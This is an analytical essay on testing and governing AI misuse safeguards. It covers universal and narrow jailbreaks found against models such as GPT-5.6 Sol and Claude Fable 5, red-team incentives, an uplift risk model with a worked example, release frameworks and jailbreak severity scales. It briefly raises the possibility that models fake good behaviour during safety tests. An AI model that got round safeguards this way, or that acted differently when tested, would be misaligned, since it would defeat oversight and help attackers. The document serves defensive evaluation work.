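Another team did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, although apparently before FAR.AI's test. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch and developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used software tools, and they didn't seem to make it less capable.

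OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that the Institute had reported and took measures against them before release. The Institute expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July and found none.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyber attacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and worked on its comparison, so he evidently doesn't regard the model's clean result there as proof that it was secure. But he and Barton-Cooper don't say who found the jailbreak or whether it worked on the version FAR.AI tested.

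Both results can be right. OpenAI's repairs may have worked, and the tests also differed. The Institute's experts could develop an attack over several hours, while FAR.AI sent prepared messages that didn't adapt to the answers. FAR.AI also tested conversations, without giving the model tools or long tasks. Repeating the Institute's attacks, and some new variations on them, on the system that FAR.AI tested would help show what explains the difference.

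GPT-5.5 had a similar history. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. FAR.AI later tested the model and found none. Two cases are too few to measure how much FAR.AI's method misses, but they support FAR.AI's description of its standard as a minimum. Failing such a test clearly shows that a model needs better safeguards, but skilled people still need to attack a model that passes.

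### Testing the wrong system

A test result applies only to the system tested. The Decoder reports that a problem with the configuration the Institute received kept it from confirming that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI may well have fixed the weakness, but the outside testers had no evidence that it had.

Developers sometimes deliberately turn safeguards off for a test. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested the model's abilities in biology with the biological filters turned off. SecureBio's tests therefore did not assess the filters.

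A model's name isn't enough to identify the system that was tested. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while the July version remained in use in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI says it applied the same safeguards to both, but a filter that works well with one version can miss something in another version's answers. The hypothetical developer should record the exact version of the model and each filter, the filter thresholds, the channel and the date with every result. If it makes the filters less strict after the test because customers complain, it needs to test them again.

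Testers can't always use the final system, because developers keep changing it until shortly before release. Clymer and colleagues accept a substitute if it is no stronger than the system customers will get. They also have to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and they defend this assumption by arguing that current models couldn't reliably fake good behaviour throughout safety testing.

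### Weak incentives and limited access

A red team may find nothing because it didn't try very hard, so Clymer and colleagues propose tying pay to results. Contractors would receive a wage plus a bonus that grows with their success, and bounty participants would earn money only for requests they fulfil. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the developer, because they could profit from a launch that a serious finding might delay. The developer would also drop contractors who do much worse than the others, partly to keep contractors from getting bored and giving up.

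Bounties can reach many more people, but their rules affect who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes on chemical, biological and similar weapons must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then judges each submission against criteria that participants can't see. Some bounties last only a month or two and cover a narrow kind of attack.

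One person who commented on OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 said the subject was close to their interests but the agreement was "a lot to ask". A bounty's results leave out people who are put off by its terms. If 50 people join and find nothing, the developer has learned only about those 50, who may be less capable than the people who stayed away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in better terms for outside testers, since both do this kind of work. Still, a company has an obvious reason to play down a jailbreak that would spoil its launch, and an independent grader would remove that temptation.

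Confidentiality also has a purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the harmful answers and full prompts secret, while letting testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. The hypothetical developer could adopt their proposal and publish its grading criteria before the bounty opens.

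Testers may also fail to find a way around the safeguards because their access was too limited. Testers who get one account for a week can't find out what someone could do with several accounts over three months, and testers who know nothing about the filters may waste days on attempts that an informed attacker would skip. The developer should ask outside evaluators to state how long they had, what they knew and which parts of the system they couldn't reach. The coverage table should mark any route they couldn't access as "untested", even if everyone expects the control to work.

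## How do test results become a decision to release?

The hypothetical developer's chat app narrowly passed its 300-hour test. But the 300 hours were a guess about how much effort a novice would put in, and they don't measure how much harm would follow. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes two things that are missing here, a measure of how well the safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk. With both, outsiders can see why a company released a model or held it back.

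Some test results need no calculation because evading the safeguards clearly takes an attacker far more time, or far less, than the model saves. Clymer and colleagues built their *uplift model* for results where the two times are closer.

### The uplift model

The uplift model compares expected annual harm with no AI assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded assistant. "Uplift" here means the yearly increase in expected harm from all novices together, rather than the increase in one person's chance of success.

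| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected harm from each success | Experts on the threat |
| *f*(*t*) | How attempts divide up by the time people invest | Experts on the threat |
| *p*(*t*) | Chance of success after investing time *t* | Experts, who also use capability tests for the unguarded model |
| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per week with the unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
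| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered | The red team |

Yearly harm is the number of attempts, times the harm per success, times the average chance of success. The average gives each amount of time the weight of the people who invest it:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

uplift = R_post − R_none

"None" stands for no assistant and "post" for the assistant with its safeguards. The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre, the success curve for the *unguarded* assistant. This is apparently a misprint for p_none, which the paper defines as the chance of success with no assistant. With the printed curve, the developer would subtract the risk of an unguarded model, and almost any safeguards would appear to make the world safer than having no model at all.

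One more equation brings in the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The safeguards make the attacker take longer to get an answer but don't change how useful the answer is. Suppose a novice makes ten requests a week and needs 100 answers to reach some stage of an attack. With the unguarded model, this takes ten weeks. If evading the safeguards for those 100 requests takes another 20 weeks, the novice reaches the same stage after 30 weeks. The novice's chance of success is therefore the same after 30 weeks with the guarded model as after ten weeks with the unguarded one.

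### A worked example

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year. Half of them invest ten weeks and half invest 30. All the success rates below are invented.

| | Success after 10 weeks | Success after 30 weeks | Yearly harm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 4% | 0.25*D* | – |
| Unguarded model | 5% | 20% | 1.25*D* | 1.00*D* |
| Guarded, evasion takes twice as long as use | 1% | 5% | 0.30*D* | 0.05*D* |
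| Guarded, evasion takes as long as use | 2% | 8% | 0.50*D* | 0.25*D* |

Without a model, the average chance of success is 2.5%, so ten attempts a year lead to an average of one success every four years and cause harm of 10 × 2.5% × *D* = 0.25*D* a year.

In the third row, someone with 30 weeks spends 20 of them on evasion and ten using the model, which gives 5%, the same as ten weeks with the unguarded model. Someone with ten weeks gets only three and a third weeks of use, which the example assumes yields 1%, no better than having no model. The safeguards cut uplift from 1.00*D* to 0.05*D*.

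Halving the evasion time raises the average chance of success from 3% to 5%. Without any model the chance would be 2.5%, so the model's uplift grows fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

The developer also needs a threshold, which Clymer and colleagues call *T*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, mentions one possible limit in its template *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025): no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The hypothetical developer chooses a similar threshold of at most one additional success every ten years, or 0.10*D* a year. The safeguards in the third row meet this threshold, but those in the fourth do not.

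The equation for the guarded model can give a negative uplift when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took nine times as long as use, someone with 30 weeks would get three weeks of use and a chance of success below 1%, compared with 4% with no model. This happens because Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep making the same requests, however long each one takes. A real attacker would give up on the model and work without it. The developer should therefore use the no-model curve wherever the guarded curve falls below it.

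The example also assumes that each answer takes about as much effort as the last. Tester C, from the earlier test of the chat app, spent 305 hours finding a universal jailbreak, which is under eight weeks at 40 hours a week, and almost no time after that. A novice as capable as C who had 30 weeks would have about 22 left to use the model freely. Drawing a straight line between the example's figures for 15 and 30 weeks of use gives that novice around a 14% chance of success. A novice with ten weeks would do no better than without the model. Yearly harm would be about 0.75*D* and uplift about 0.50*D*, five times the threshold.

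Yet C's result passed the chat app's test. That test covered only people who try for up to 300 hours, while the uplift model also includes people who keep trying after that. If the experts expect many people to continue past 300 hours, the developer's requirement is too weak.

### The safety case, claim by claim

A risk estimate below the threshold is only as reliable as the claims it depends on. Clymer and colleagues set out these claims as a safety case, in which each claim needs its own evidence.

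| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The assistant can push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one particular path to harm | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The test requests represent what those novices would ask | Expert judgement |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones customers get | The test differs only in more frequent repairs, which experts judge wouldn't flatter the result |
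| Red-team members are more capable than novices, with equal resources and good reasons to try | Hiring records, pay and access |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that hidden bad behaviour is implausible here |
| The estimate doesn't overstate the time lost to bans | A separate red team, with an expert adjustment for illegal methods |
| The uplift model doesn't understate today's risk | Expert judgement of its assumptions and inputs |
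| If the safeguards suddenly failed, risk would stay below the threshold for at least a month | A simulation, with expert judgement of its assumptions |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month of identifying the problem | The developer's written policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The same policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

If every claim holds and the forecast for the next month is below *T*, the developer can release the assistant.

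A reviewer can use the table to see which claims to question. Most rows include expert judgement, and the last two depend on the developer keeping its promises. The developer's own staff could also undermine the evidence for some claims. Clymer and colleagues want the test requests kept from the team that builds the safeguards, because that team could otherwise tune the filters to those requests and leave the model vulnerable to similar ones.

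The hypothetical developer couldn't claim that novices are the only people the model could help, because its list of threat actors includes a criminal group. It would need a second safety case for that group, with different success curves and a stronger red team. It also couldn't simply assert that no outsider will remove the safeguards, because the list includes a state that could steal the model. It would need evidence about the security of the weights.

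### Why one month?

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month allowed for correcting a deployment is arbitrary. They use a simulation of many possible futures to test whether it is short enough. In the simulation, novices begin attempts at random times, and on a chosen day somebody releases a universal jailbreak. From then on, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that repairs the safeguards within one month, or restricts access if it can't repair them, acts in time.

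The delay exists because attacks of this kind take a long time. People who are partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears keep the progress they have made and go faster from there. For example, a novice might have 30 weeks to spend and face safeguards that take twice as long to evade as the model takes to use. By week 15, this person has had five weeks' worth of help. If a universal jailbreak then appears and nobody fixes it, the remaining 15 weeks all count, so the total is 20 weeks' worth of help and the chance of success is between 8% and 20%. If the developer restores the safeguards after four weeks, the total is under 13 weeks' worth and the chance is between 5% and 8%. Without the jailbreak, the chance would have been 5%.

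However, the developer's month starts when it identifies the problem, while the simulation's three months start when the jailbreak appears. The developer therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak. If a jailbreak circulated privately for ten weeks, the three months would run out before the developer had finished responding, so the red team has to keep searching after release. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers practise their response before launch.

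The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which seems optimistic. News of a working method could attract people who had never considered an attack, and risk would then rise sooner. A cautious developer would rerun the simulation with twice as many attempts after the jailbreak and see how much of the three months was left.

### Guessed inputs

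Nobody has good data on how many novices attempt a serious attack each year or how often they succeed, so both numbers are guesses. Errors in the two guesses affect the answer in different ways.

| Change to the example (evasion takes twice as long as use) | Uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05*D* |
| 30 attempts a year instead of ten | 0.15*D* |
| Success without the model after 30 weeks is 3%, not 4% | 0.10*D* |
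| The model attracts two additional attempts a year | 0.11*D* |
| Everybody invests 30 weeks | 0.10*D* |
| Everybody invests ten weeks | 0 |

The number of attempts multiplies the uplift both with and without safeguards, so the safeguards remove 95% of it whether there are ten attempts or 30. But with 30 attempts, the remaining uplift would exceed the threshold. An error of one percentage point in the no-model success rate doubles the calculated uplift, because the uplift is the difference between two small numbers that are nearly equal.

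The row with two additional attempts breaks one of the risk model's six assumptions, that a fixed number of people try each year whatever the developer releases. The model also assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. The last two assumptions are that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that they benefit from only a fixed number of answers a day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the six assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. For instance, it could set the number of attempts high enough to include people the assistant might attract.

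They call the whole thing "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn against adding caution at every step, since an evaluation that always finds danger will "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

This defence works well when the developer uses the model to compare options. The developer can learn that doubling evasion time matters far more than it seems to, or that the success rate without the AI model needs more research, without trusting any single figure. The defence is weaker when a release depends on whether uplift is 0.09*D* or 0.11*D*, because a company that wants to launch could sincerely choose the experts and inputs that favour release. The developer should settle the inputs before it sees the red team's results, ask experts for ranges, and report which inputs would reverse the decision.

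### Harms that need only a few requests

The safety case depends on attacks being slow. Suppose an attack takes one day and a few answers, and a universal jailbreak raises the chance of success from 4% to 20%. With ten attempts a year, about 0.83 would fall within the month the developer allows itself to respond. The jailbreak would add 0.83 × 16% × *D*, or about 0.13*D*, in that month alone. This exceeds the developer's threshold for the whole year, even if the developer discovers the jailbreak on the first day and responds within the month as promised.

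Clymer and colleagues leave attacks this fast as an open question, but the hypothetical developer has to plan for them. It could respond faster. If it can suspend cyber-related answers within a day of finding a jailbreak, the same calculation gives about 0.004*D*. It could also reduce the harm outside the AI model. In the uplift model, better security at the target lowers either *D* or the chance of success, so the developer can count such measures if it can show how large their effect is.

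### Four rules for release

Clymer and colleagues' method is only a proposal, and companies currently use looser rules. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out Google's procedure. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. GovAI has sketched a scale of "safeguard levels" for biological misuse.

| | What must hold | Who decides | Who checks | When evidence is thin |
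|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Estimated risk is below a number | The developer | Experts and red teams that the developer hires | Inputs that overstate risk |
| Google | Added likelihood of harm is "acceptable" | An internal governance function | Outsiders "where required or appropriate" | Judgement, in proportion to the risk |
| EU code | Risk meets criteria that the developer has set | The developer | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Safety margins |
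| GovAI | The safeguard level suits the threat actors | The company, unless a regulator adopts the scale | Anyone who can compare published results | Not yet settled |

### Google's safety cases

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't help an attacker enough to matter, because it fails at tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. In a *control* case, the model can help, and the developer argues that safeguards keep the risk low. The researchers propose testing a control case by listing the assumptions it depends on and looking for ways each one could fail. If a tester finds a failure, the developer decides whether the case still holds or needs repair. The researchers would give testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or less sensitive filters, to make up for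 attackers who try harder than the testers do.

Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a *critical capability level*, the point at which, without safeguards, the model could contribute to severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Google also tracks a lower level, at which it assesses the remaining risk without a full safety case. Google's governance function can waive the usual capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

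The governance function may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will offer the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other public models can do. The last factor can decide the outcome. In the worked example, the weaker safeguards failed with an uplift of 0.25*D*. If a rival's badly guarded model already gave novices a 2% or 8% chance of success, yearly harm would be 0.50*D* with or without the new model, so the new model's uplift would be zero. Google defines its critical levels against a world without generative AI, which prevents a rival's model from making Google's seem less capable, but a rival's weak safeguards can still make Google's look sufficient. This is why the hypothetical developer excluded guarded competitors from its baseline.

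Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outsider can check that Google followed its procedure but would struggle to show that it reached the wrong answer.

OpenAI's rules have had the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the company listed possible tests of its safeguards, including red-teaming and jailbreak bounties, without committing to run them. Its Safety Advisory Group would judge at the time whether the safeguards were sufficient. A group that has set no standard beforehand will find it easier to approve a product the company wants to launch, although judgement isn't necessarily worse than a formula based on guesses.

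### The European code

The EU code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and considers its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Companies that sign the code commit to writing down what risk they will accept, using criteria that are largely their own, and to deciding on that basis whether to develop, sell or use a model.

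METR's template shows how a company might do this, though METR cautions that the template may not fully follow the code and that the safeguards it lists may be insufficient. Under the template, the company adds a safety margin to each risk to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, improvements made after testing, and the chance that people get around the safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, or may soon become so, the company doesn't proceed until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. If the model is already on sale, the company restricts or withdraws it.

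The template treats biology and cybersecurity differently. For a model that could help non-experts with chemical or biological weapons, the developer has to verify that red-teamers can't find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work. For a model with dangerous cyber abilities, it has to check users' identities, monitor them and make its "best effort" at refusals and filters. Filters that any competent attacker could defeat would satisfy the cyber rule, as long as they were the developer's best effort. METR wrote these rules as examples, and a developer would do better to apply the biological standard to both.

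### GovAI's safeguard levels

Under the other rules, each company judges its own work against its own standard, a problem that a common scale would address. GovAI proposes combining the results for filters, access controls, monitoring and other safeguards into one level, and using that level to judge whether a deployment is adequate against a given type of threat actor. It also wants the required safeguards to become stronger as a model's uplift grows *within* a capability tier, so that a model far beyond a threshold needs stronger safeguards than one just over it.

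Combining the results is the hard part. The level should reflect the weakest route that the actor in question could take. If it were an average, excellent filters could hide the fact that nobody reads the cloud partner's log, and attackers would use the partner. For the same reason, a safeguard that nobody has tested should count as absent.

### Who checks the developer?

Under all of these rules, the people who decide whether to release a model usually work for the company that profits from it. Outside evaluators can make it harder to hide a bad result, but they can't remove this conflict of interest.

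The EU code goes furthest. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must arrange independent outside evaluations unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. METR's template limits both exceptions by requiring the company to search for evaluators early and to compare its model with one that has passed a full assessment or was on sale before 10 July 2025. The new model must also score no higher than the older one on relevant capability tests, apart from minor differences, and raise no new kinds of risk. Without conditions like these, a company could approve a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last.

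An outside evaluator needs rules of its own. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological abilities before release, publishes the principles it follows in every assessment so that readers can check how it works. Those principles build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The developer should also say which claims in its safety case each outsider examined. An outsider could usefully examine the claims in the table above that rest on expert judgement, and consult different experts.

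Governments may also want a say in whether a model is released, and it helps to agree on a procedure before launch. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected companies and agencies gave defenders time to prepare, but only because one company chose to act responsibly. When people feared that others could get around the safeguards of Fable, the public version, officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. With an agreed procedure, both sides would have known what evidence could delay the release and who had the authority to delay it.

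### Deciding with thin evidence

When the evidence is thin, someone has to decide how cautious to be. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, argues that companies should commit in advance to the margins that trigger stronger measures, because this leaves less room for motivated reasoning after the tests. Triggers designed for partial evidence would also favour caution. As an example of such caution, the post cites Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos and Fable 5 had passed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Anthropic still introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapons.

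The hypothetical developer could calculate uplift twice, once with its best estimates and once with pessimistic ones, and fix the consequences beforehand:

- If both figures are below the threshold, it releases the model.
- If only the best estimate is below, it releases the model to a limited group and collects the missing evidence.
- If the best estimate is above, it strengthens the safeguards or doesn't release.

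For the chat app, the best estimate is 0.05*D*. The pessimistic estimate is 0.16*D*, which assumes that the success rate without the model after 30 weeks is 3% and that the model attracts two additional attempts. The developer therefore releases the app to a limited group first. If vetting keeps out nine in ten of the novices who would misuse it, even the pessimistic uplift falls to about 0.016*D*. The developer shouldn't treat a first month without incident as proof that wider release is safe, because vetted customers are the people least likely to attack the app.

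### One decision for four channels

The developer also has to decide which channels to open. GovAI's advice to judge each deployment separately is a good start, but the results interact. Suppose that in the chat app evasion takes twice as long as use, but through the cloud partner, where nobody bans suspicious accounts, it takes only as long as use. Judged separately, the chat app passes with an uplift of 0.05*D* and the partner fails with 0.25*D*. If the developer opens both, attackers who know about the difference will go to the partner, and the total uplift will be close to 0.25*D* however good the chat app's safeguards are.

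The developer should therefore begin with the best-protected channel and add others only while the total stays below the threshold. It opens the chat app to its limited group. The partner has to wait until somebody reads its log and bans people, and a red team has repeated the test on the partner's channel. The fine-tuning service has no test results yet, so it stays closed.

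## What have bypasses found after release shown?

Once the hypothetical developer releases its chat app, people it didn't hire can look for bypasses, and the developer begins to learn whether its assessment was right. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days later, a US government order over a reported jailbreak led the company to withdraw the model. It remained unclear how much harm the jailbreak could have done.

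### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

In the month before this launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

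The testers did find weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Fable 5's model card, in which Anthropic reported that the Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the Institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request the jailbreak unblocked, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim. Anthropic also warned at launch that probably no model could be made completely resistant to jailbreaks.

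Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export controls, the rules that normally limit sales of sensitive technology abroad. The order barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or the less guarded Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

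On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### What had Amazon found?

On 12 June, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

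Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also says that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the government acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 26 June, CNAS still considered the severity contested. Amazon took part in the review of its report, but neither Anthropic nor CNAS quotes Amazon's view of how serious the finding was.

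Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of the researchers' view, so it carries less weight than a finding published by CAISI would.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that finding the flaws in Amazon's report gave attackers little help. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself gives them little help, because a method that gets Fable 5 to look for simple flaws might also get it to look for difficult ones. A better test would use the technique on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report.

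The exploit code is also hard to classify. In its July list of what its filters should stop, Anthropic puts exploit development in the high-risk group, well above the routine work it blocks as a precaution. The type of request alone therefore wouldn't justify calling this exploit harmless, and that judgment depends on what other models can do.

### Which assumptions failed?

Anthropic's main forecast held up. It had expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the controls ended. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also found none in July. The assumptions that failed were about what would happen after someone reported a narrow jailbreak.

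CNAS lists possible responses to a jailbreak that range from repairing it to ending public access. Between these are correcting the safeguards more broadly and limiting access to people with verified identities. The order required Anthropic to restrict access for only some users, but Anthropic had no way to check nationality, so it ended access for everyone. The hypothetical developer has the same problem with its API, where it may not know who its customers' users are. Before launch, it should practise a partial shutdown and find out which groups of users it can cut off without affecting the rest.

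Another failed assumption was that everyone agreed on what the safeguards were for. On launch day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a model that would be blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Anyone who expected that would consider the safeguards to have failed if the model found even one software flaw. But Anthropic's list, published in July, shows that the company wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find. If a developer publishes its safeguard requirement before release, people can at least argue about whether the safeguards meet it.

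The tests before launch also focused on universal jailbreaks, while the government acted on a narrow one. Anthropic objected that recalling models for a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. The objection is fair, since no current model could meet a standard that ruled out every narrow jailbreak, but it would apply equally to one that helped someone shut down a hospital. A developer needs to decide in advance how severe a narrow jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

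A developer also can't assume it will have time to fix problems. A safety case might allow a month for correcting a dangerous deployment, but Fable 5 was offline three days after launch.

### What did the new classifier fix?

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that any answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique. Variations on it might work more often, and someone who can keep trying is more likely to get an answer eventually.

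The classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. A user might therefore still get the help that worried the government. If Anthropic is right that this help is harmless, the change hardly matters. The change makes most sense as protection in case the technique also works on flaws that only Fable 5 can find, a possibility Anthropic's published tests didn't cover.

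At launch, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The new classifier causes more false alarms in coding, which has probably raised that figure, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no common scale for describing the problem. Software security has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that organisations know which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard like this.

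In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four axes:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell which answers work.
- *Breadth of capability gain*: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
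- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

The assessor adds the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. People can raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

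A bypass that gives no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same discovery is a large capability gain in 2021 but none today, so its rating falls to CJS-0 even if the technique is public and a beginner could use it. A severity rating therefore needs a date, and the developer has to recheck it as other tools change.

The Frontier Model Forum followed in November 2026 with version 1.0 of its own framework, which scores four similar factors from 0 to 3. Ferreira explains that the first two measure severity, the other two measure likelihood, and the final rating is their sum. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

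| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How widely it works | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily people can use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily people can find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Highest score for gain | Output as good as an expert's, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
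| How the scores combine | Added; people may only raise the result | Added, with capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum's top score for capability gain will mean something different each year. A jailbreak that restores everything a 2028 model can do will probably be more dangerous than one that does the same for a 2026 model, but both could score 3. The meaning of Anthropic's comparison with human experts should change more slowly.

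### Would these scales have settled the argument?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique offered nothing beyond existing tools, which would make its capability gain zero and its rating CJS-0. An official who thought the exploit code helped attackers would score the gain at 1 or more and go on to score the other axes. The two sides would still disagree, as they did in June, but they could test the disputed point by giving the same tasks to other models.

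Both scales depend heavily on this one score, and the people most likely to assign it work for the developer. The Forum counts black-market services and less guarded models as existing tools. In Ferreira's example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero because attackers can already hire people to do it. That score is reasonable when a developer is deciding what to repair first. But to check the jailbreak against its safeguard requirement, the hypothetical developer has to score it again using its own, stricter baseline.

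Another problem with adding the scores is that very different bypasses can get the same total. Under the Forum's system, a little-known technique that restores nearly all of a model's abilities might score 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, and a public trick that helps slightly with a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. Using capability gain as a ceiling should keep the second rating down. Anthropic's draft applies such a ceiling only when the gain is zero.

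Adding scores can be defended mathematically if each additional point multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, say three, on every axis. Adding points then amounts to multiplying those quantities, which is how people usually combine severity and likelihood. But Anthropic's draft gives no evidence that a point of discoverability matters as much as a point of capability gain.

Discoverability can also change suddenly. A confidential technique scores zero until someone posts it online, so the developer should work out the rating for both the confidential and the public case, and prepare its response to the higher rating in advance.

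Other scales include factors that these two leave out. CNAS proposes a "depth" axis, which records whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task. This axis would have recorded how the AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 grew within days. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of its score on the share of AI companies affected, 15% on the share of models affected, 30% on how many subjects the technique works for and 30% on how faithful the answers are. In its example, a technique scores 6.95 out of 10 because it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works in two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity. The score helps with deciding whom to warn, but it doesn't account for what attackers can already do without the jailbreak.

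A single rating can also hide differences between deployments. Kumari reports in *Explained* that, in Microsoft's view, severity depends on consequences, such as access to private data or automated actions, and not on the technique alone. A jailbreak that only produces text in the chat app might cause an agent to delete a customer's files. The hypothetical developer should therefore rate a finding separately for each channel.

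### Returning a finding to the map

Suppose that a month after the launch, a customer reports that the chat app will help someone break into a network if the requests look like routine work. The developer blocks the method and records a severity rating. It then has to find out what was wrong with its assessment.

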